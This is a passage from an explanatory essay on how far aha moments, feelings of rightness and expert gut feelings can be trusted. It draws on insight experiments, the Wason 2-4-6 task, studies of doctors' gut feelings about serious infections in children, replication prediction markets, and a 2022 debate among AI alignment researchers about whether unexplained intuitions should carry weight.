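| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

Insight answers were more accurate every time, but on TriBond about six in ten were still wrong.

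Salvi and colleagues think that insight answers are more accurate because they come to mind all at once or not at all. A person who is working step by step when time runs out can guess based on what they have so far, while a person waiting for an insight has nothing to offer. Suppose each of them solves 20 problems out of 40. The first person guesses on the other 20 and gets two right, so 22 of their 40 answers are correct, or 55 percent. The second leaves the other 20 blank, so all 20 of their answers are correct. They were equally good at solving the problems, and their accuracy differs only because the first person guessed.

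People may also report an aha partly because they have already checked the answer. Someone who thinks of *sea* can try it with *salt*, *deep* and *foam* in a second or two. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, found that aha experiences were associated with accuracy even on problems that are not supposed to need insight. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results whether the feeling just accompanies correct answers or reflects a special way of reaching them.

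### Aha feelings and unrelated claims

If people treat an aha moment as a sign of truth, an aha moment about something else might make a claim more convincing. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues tested this with 300 people in *The dark side of Eureka* (2020). They scrambled one word in a claim and had people unscramble it before judging whether the claim was true. Indiana Public Media's *How Eureka Moments Can Warp Our Judgement* gives the example "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". People rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the claims were false.

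Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, using claims that nobody can easily check, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". People saw the claim with "illusion" scrambled as "oinliusl" and had 15 seconds to unscramble it. They then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). In the first of two samples of 1,500 people, the average rating was 7.2 when people reported an aha and 6.4 when they did not. The second sample gave almost the same result.

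A weakness of this comparison is that the experimenters could not control who had an aha. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may find the missing word more easily, and so be more likely to have an aha. Comparing randomly assigned groups is fairer. In a second experiment, people who solved the anagram as part of the claim gave an average rating of 6.9. People who solved the anagram by itself, waited ten seconds and then saw the claim gave an average of 6.0, the same as people who rated each claim before solving an unrelated anagram. The effect therefore disappeared when the aha came earlier, but the people who solved the anagram first differed both in having a delay and in not completing the claim themselves.

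The findings that sudden insights are more accurate and that they mislead people concern different claims. In the 2022 study, people who had an aha were more likely to have solved the anagram, so the feeling was good evidence that "oinliusl" spells "illusion". People also treated it as evidence about free will, which it was not, because an anagram is equally easy to solve whether or not the sentence around it is true. A scientist could make the same mistake after suddenly seeing how a theory explains one puzzling result, if the pleasure of that discovery makes the rest of the theory seem truer.

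People can also have an aha experience when their answer is wrong. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people first saw words related to a theme, then tried to solve anagrams that looked like a word on that theme but had a different solution. Most of the aha experiences on these anagrams came with the wrong word. These false insights felt weaker than true ones, so the strength of the feeling still gave people some information about whether they were right. How often an aha is right depends on the problem. The answer that fits a person's associations is often right on an ordinary puzzle, but a magician or an experimenter can design a puzzle where it is usually wrong.

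### The feeling of rightness

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues studied when people check their first answers. They gave people reasoning problems and asked for the first answer that came to mind, along with how right it felt, which Thompson called the *feeling of rightness*. People could then take as long as they liked before giving a final answer. When the first answer felt less right, they spent longer reconsidering it and were more likely to change it. The feeling of rightness was stronger when the first answer had come quickly.

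How quickly an answer comes to mind is not always a good guide to whether it is right. In a standard problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. If 10 cents feels right because it comes to mind easily, people have little reason to do the sum and find their mistake.

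Beucler and De Neys used Thompson's method with word puzzles. To make careful thought harder, they gave people only six or eight seconds for a first answer and had them remember a pattern of crosses in a grid at the same time. People then saw the puzzle again and could take as long as they liked. About 49 percent of first answers and about 66 percent of final answers were correct. Roughly 70 percent of the correct final answers had been correct the first time.

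Beucler and De Neys conclude that solving such problems often requires no extended deliberation. This is reasonable if it means that right answers often come quickly, though six seconds allows at least a little thought. But people could not safely skip the second stage, because half of their first answers were wrong. On the hardest puzzles, only about a third of the correct final answers had been correct from the start.

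People were also more confident in their first answers when they were right. Beucler and De Neys point out that a wrong word usually fails to fit one of the three clues, which lowers confidence. In the bat-and-ball problem, nothing about "10 cents" looks wrong until someone adds up the prices. So the feeling of rightness seems to track accuracy best where a mistake is easy to notice. Even with the word puzzles, though, among people who began with a wrong answer, those who felt less sure of it were no more likely to find the right one later.

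### Testing a guess with examples that fit it

Someone who decides to check a hunch can still choose a poor test. In an experiment published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. They could propose as many as they liked before announcing the rule.

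Wason's rule was any three numbers in ascending order, but many people guess that the numbers have to go up by two. They try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times, and announce their guess with confidence. Only six of the 29 students found the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one.

Every set that goes up by two is also in ascending order, so no example that fits the guess could have shown the guess to be wrong. The answer to 8, 10, 12 is "yes" under either rule, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. A student who tried 1, 2, 3 would have learned that the guess was wrong, because the guess implies a "no" and the answer is "yes".

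In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that whether it is irrational to test a guess with examples that fit it depends on how the guess relates to the truth, although people often cite this result as proof that it is irrational. Suppose the rule had been three consecutive even numbers. Then 7, 9, 11 would fit the guess but not the rule, so the student would discover the mistake by trying an example they expected to succeed. This way of testing is also sensible when successes are rare. A chemist who suspects that a certain metal is a good catalyst should try that metal, since she would learn very little about it from a hundred failures with other metals.

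Wason's first example made the task harder, because 2, 4, 6 suggests a rule much narrower than the real one. But that didn't excuse his students for avoiding a test like 1, 2, 3, which carried no penalty. Thinking about two rules at once seems to help. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues told people that every set of numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED", and asked them to find the rule for each. The task was logically the same, since a MED was a set that broke Wason's rule, but people did much better. A set that goes down, which was only a failure under the original instructions, was now an example of a MED and so helped them find one of the two rules.

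### From word puzzles to research

Scientists also have to decide which problems to work on and how to test their guesses, but their problems differ from these puzzles. A person looking for *sea* already knows the word, can check it immediately, and knows that many of the puzzles were written to have an answer. A scientist may not know whether a problem has a solution, may need years to test one, and may lack a concept that the solution requires.

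Öllinger and von Müller describe a case of this kind. The psychologist Max Wertheimer discussed relativity with Albert Einstein in 1916 and later wrote about how Einstein had arrived at it. From early on, Einstein sensed that the experimental findings did not fit the accepted theory, much as people sense that a triad is incoherent. He could reconcile them only after giving up the assumption that time measurements are the same for every observer. Finding a link between ideas that physicists already accepted was not enough. This looks more like the nine-dot problem than a word triad, so it would be risky to expect a physicist's hunches to work as Bowers's task suggests.

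The percentages don't carry over to research either. An experimenter can raise or lower the accuracy of people's hunches by choosing easier or more misleading puzzles, and nobody knows which mixture would match the problems in a particular science. The triad experiments do show that people can sense something about a problem before they can explain it, and the anagram experiments show that a feeling of truth can come from something irrelevant. Both findings probably apply to scientists, who presumably use the same kind of memory, but the size of either effect in a laboratory meeting is unknown.

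Zander and colleagues also report on researchers who collected accounts of insights from inventors, firefighters, managers and others. Many of these people felt they were getting closer before they found the answer. Some never got stuck, and some had no aha moment. Real-world insights may therefore be more gradual than those on the nine-dot problem.

But the accounts rely on memory. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on laboratory meetings and later asked the scientists when they had had their important insights. Their recollections sometimes conflicted with what he had seen.

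## How expert hunches fare when outcomes are known

Experts tend to remember their good hunches, so a fairer test records their hunches beforehand and compares them with what happens. On such tests, experts in some fields do very well, while those in others do no better than amateurs.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under great time pressure, while Kahneman had run many experiments in which intuitive judgements went wrong. They expected to disagree, but found that they agreed about most things and wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together.

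Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can work only if:

1. the environment is regular enough to contain signs of what is going on or about to happen; and
2. the expert has had a chance to learn those signs, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

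Chess meets both conditions. Masters learn an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about ten years, and they lose games when they misjudge a position. Firefighting mostly meets them too. A burning building often gives signs before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether it did. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. The researchers had expected them to choose between two plans.

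Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed intensive-care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. The researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Interviews like these can show what nurses notice, but not how often they have the same feeling about a healthy baby.

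Long-range political forecasting seems to meet neither condition. Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts of political and economic events for fifteen years and found that the experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term forecasting of this kind is impossible because history is too complex. Their example is the twentieth century, which would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

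That conclusion goes further than Tetlock's result. His experts also had to wait years for feedback, so they might have failed even if useful signs existed. Evidence other than the experts' own success can help show whether an environment is regular. For example, researchers can test whether a statistical formula predicts anything in it.

Formulas often do better than experts when the signs are weak. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, formulas were more accurate in 63, experts were more accurate in 8, and the rest showed no real difference. One reason is that people are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The clinicians' intuitions contained useful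 information that they applied inconsistently.

### Doctors' gut feelings

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, counted false alarms as well as successes. They studied 3,890 children in Flanders, Belgium, who saw a general practitioner or community paediatrician about a recent illness. At the end of each consultation, before any further tests, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why. A panel that had not seen these answers later identified the 21 children who had been admitted to hospital for at least a day with a serious infection, such as pneumonia or meningitis.

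The most interesting group is the 3,369 children whose illness did not look serious to the doctor, because for them a gut feeling that something was wrong contradicted the rest of the assessment.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

Doctors had the feeling for two of the six seriously ill children (33 percent) and for 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3 percent). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 25.5, compared with about 1.6 for people's feelings about word triads.

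Even so, 44 of the 46 gut feelings were false alarms. The chance of a serious infection was 6 in 3,369, or about 0.2 percent, before taking the feeling into account, and 2 in 46, or about 4 percent, afterwards. A doctor with this feeling should be much more worried, but should still expect the child to be fine.

These figures depend on two children. If the doctor had not had the feeling about one of them, the ratio would have been about 13. The study gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.9 to 82. With the same starting risk, a ratio of 7.9 would mean about a 1.4 percent chance of serious infection, and a ratio of 82 about a 13 percent chance.

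A 4 percent chance of something like meningitis is still a good reason to act. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. A doctor can do all of this without believing that the child is seriously ill. The absence of a gut feeling is much less informative, since doctors had none about four of the six sick children.

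Experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than their junior colleagues'. Kahneman and Klein's second condition, an adequate opportunity to learn, may explain why. At these rates, a doctor would have one correct gut feeling in about 1,700 consultations where the child did not look seriously ill, and a false one in about every 77. Hardly anyone could learn from personal experience how far to trust the feeling, since even a rough estimate took the records of many doctors.

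The doctors' gut feelings were probably based partly on information from the parents. The odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times as high when parents worried that this illness was different from earlier ones, though that figure is also very imprecise. A doctor who has already taken the parents' worry into account should therefore give the gut feeling less weight. Doctors also referred more of the children they had a gut feeling about, and extra testing may have made those children more likely to be admitted to hospital.

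A larger English study was less encouraging. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and other signs of respiratory infection. Clinicians reported a gut feeling for 20 percent of them. Of these children, 1.8 percent went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7 percent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as wheezing and age, gut feeling had no detectable predictive value. But clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82 percent of the children they had a gut feeling about and to 26 percent of the others.

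The English clinicians probably used "gut feeling" for almost any child who looked ill, so the feeling added little to what they had already observed. Turnbull and colleagues also tested a narrower definition, closer to the Belgian one, and found no link, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

How worried a doctor should be also depends on how common the illness is. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* studied 162 feverish children in emergency care, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. The likelihood ratio for a gut feeling was 3.1, so the feeling would raise the chance of infection from 28 to about 55 percent. This is much weaker evidence than the Belgian doctors' feeling, but it should leave a doctor far more worried because the risk started much higher.

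A gut feeling can also be one item on a checklist. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for family doctors that flags a child if the doctor has a gut feeling about the illness, or if the child has breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, or, between the ages of 1 and 2½, diarrhoea. The rule catches 97 percent of serious infections but also flags 13 percent of the other children, so it is mainly useful for deciding which children not to worry about.

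### Predicting whether a finding will replicate

Researchers can test their judgement by predicting the result of repeating a published experiment. Anna Dreber, Colin Camerer and their colleagues ran several such projects. Researchers first answered a survey about each finding, then traded contracts that paid out only if the finding replicated. If a contract that pays 1 token sells for 0.70, the traders as a group give the finding roughly a 70 percent chance of replicating.

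*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects. In the last column, a market counts as right if its final price was on the correct side of 0.50.

| Findings | Number | Replicated | Average price | Market right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% |
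| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% |

Giving the same answer for every finding would have been right about half the time, so the markets' 73 percent accuracy shows some skill. The surveys were right 66 percent of the time. In economics, though, the market did no better than predicting that all 18 findings would replicate.

Newer results are similar. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for 3,000 papers and checked them against 37 replications. Prediction markets were right 73 percent of the time, and groups that discussed each claim in a structured way were right 68 percent.

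Researchers also tend to be too optimistic. In the pooled projects, they expected 63 percent of findings to replicate, 14 points more than did. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found similar optimism about classic experiments in psychology and decision-making. The markets predicted that 70 percent would replicate, and 57 percent did. Subtracting the earlier 14 points would have given 56 percent, close to the actual rate. A record of past forecasts can therefore help correct a hunch, but the same correction would have made an accurate average forecast for the *Science* and *Nature* papers much worse.

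The researchers making these forecasts could look up each study's *p-value*, so their forecasts were not pure hunches. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) turned p-values into forecasts using an estimate of how large the real effects in each field tend to be. They scored both the p-value forecasts and the market prices on 70 findings by averaging the squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent would score 0.25. The p-value forecasts scored 0.216 and the market prices 0.220.

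That difference is too small to show that the formula is better. But the traders could read the studies and draw on years of experience, and on average they had no visible advantage over a formula that used only the reported statistics. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports a similar result. Opening prices based on p-values were right 76 percent of the time, and final prices, after trading, were right 69 percent of the time.

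### Predicting new experiments

In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 participants tried to predict the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses. The participants had no p-values to consult because no one had run the experiments yet. There was little sign that they could predict the results, but with so few people and hypotheses, the study could easily have missed a modest ability.

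In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope found more skill in expert forecasts. They ran an online experiment in which people pressed two keys as quickly as they could, with different incentives for different groups. They gave 208 academic experts the results for three levels of pay and asked them to predict the results for 15 other treatments. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts.

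Averages do well because people's errors partly cancel. If the true answer is 2,000 key presses and two experts say 1,900 and 2,200, they are wrong by 100 and 200, but their average is wrong by only 50. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel, which is why averaging didn't remove the optimism about replication.

DellaVigna and Pope found that senior and highly cited experts were no more accurate than the others, and neither were those who had worked in the relevant field. As a group, the experts beat non-experts at predicting the numbers but not at ranking the treatments. DellaVigna and Pope also selected a group of non-experts using measures of effort, confidence and ability, and this group did better than the experts. It is not very surprising that seniority didn't help, since researchers get plenty of feedback on their papers but seldom on numerical forecasts they wrote down beforehand.

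### When feedback is late, missing or misleading

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidates. He called this the *illusion of validity*. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, partly because people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor.

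Feedback can also be misleading. In the early twentieth century, one physician often felt that certain hospital patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them did develop typhoid because he had infected them, which made his hunches look very accurate.

More often, professionals get good feedback on one part of their work and little on another. A psychotherapist can see how a patient responds during a session but may never learn how the patient is doing ten years later. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will do well, yet have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Their success with the first question can make them overconfident about the second.

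Even an honest record takes a long time to build when outcomes are distant. Suppose someone makes one ten-year forecast a year, each on a yes-or-no question with even odds. After two decades, about ten of the forecasts can be checked, and seven were right. A forecaster who is right 70 percent of the time is only about 2.3 times as likely to get exactly this score as someone tossing a coin, which is weaker evidence of skill than a chess player can get from a week of games.

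People in such fields can make shorter-term predictions on related questions, though skill at these may not carry over to longer-term ones. They can also look for mistakes before the outcome is known. In Klein's *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts, but doesn't show how often their hunches are right.

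### Should an unexplained intuition carry weight?

AI alignment researchers disagreed about this in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky was very confident in his pessimistic views about the field but said he had found it hard to explain the ideas behind them. Other researchers couldn't simply wait to see whether he was right, because his views concerned AI systems that nobody had built yet.

Ngo argued that if Yudkowsky understood these ideas well enough to justify so much confidence, he would have found them easier to explain. Another participant objected that experts can have correct intuitions they can't put into words. Others may reasonably ask for an explanation before they agree, but an expert's own confidence should depend on how likely the expert is to be right.

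The case of the neonatal nurses supports this objection, since they could detect infections before they could explain how. But they had also seen many sick babies and learned their blood test results. An expert without that kind of feedback may feel just as sure and be wrong.

Ngo replied that how far someone's intuitions can go beyond what they can explain is a judgement call. He thought an expert should at least find it easier to explain an idea to other experts than to the public, and that people are more likely to be right if they know what evidence would strengthen their view. He had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions rather than explanations of the past, and trusted Yudkowsky's intuitions less when Yudkowsky seemed confused about why this mattered.

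Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted that intuitions might justify high confidence without a clear explanation, but thought they usually need support from some kind of successful prediction. One option is to predict events from a distance. Given a few years, an expert can usually do this in a form others can check. Someone who doesn't should worry that they are only misremembering their past views as better than they were.

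Christiano also proposed testing intuitions against forms of reasoning that people already trust. An expert may be unable to write down a convincing argument for their whole view, but when people look closely at particular arguments, the expert should turn out to be right more often than others.

An expert could write down an opinion on 20 technical disputes before anyone has worked through them. People on both sides could then settle each dispute by calculation or a small experiment. Getting 15 right would be fairly impressive, because someone guessing at random would do that well only about 2 percent of the time. The test is useful because nobody has to wait decades for the results. But the disputes people can settle now may be unlike the ones they care about most, so success on them would support the larger view only indirectly.

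People can explore an intuition without believing it. Ngo found Yudkowsky's intuitions interesting and valuable, and suggested that those who shared them work them out in detail, perhaps with simple models, instead of defending them in general terms.

### Why starting points seldom have a track record

A track record requires many hunches of the same kind and an independent way to check which were right. "Needless suffering is bad" is a single claim, and no later event will show whether it is true. Verdicts about imaginary cases are more numerous, but people can usually check them only against other intuitions, so a philosopher who recorded 500 of them would still not know how often she was right.

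One exception is logicians' sense of what is obvious, which has a partial track record because a false axiom sometimes leads to a contradiction, as one of Frege's did. But a false axiom may also lead to no contradiction, and then nobody can find the mistake this way.

It is reasonable to test a person's intuitions on cases with known answers and then trust them on cases without, if both kinds of case require the same skill. A doctor whose gut feelings about sick children have usually been right deserves some trust about a similar child who moves away before anyone learns the diagnosis. But auditors who are good at checking what customers owe a company may be much worse at spotting fraud, although both tasks involve accounts. Likewise, a philosopher who can nearly always tell whether a proof is valid may have no special insight into whether it is wrong to push a man off a bridge. To check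 whether the skill carries over, we would need some answers about cases like the bridge that don't rest on intuition.

Philosophers could track how accurate some of their hunches are. A philosopher may sense that an argument contains a logical mistake before she finds it, and careful work will often show whether it does. If she keeps a record and finds she is right eight times in ten, she has a good reason to reread the next argument that gives her this feeling. The record would be very little evidence about whether that argument's premises are true.
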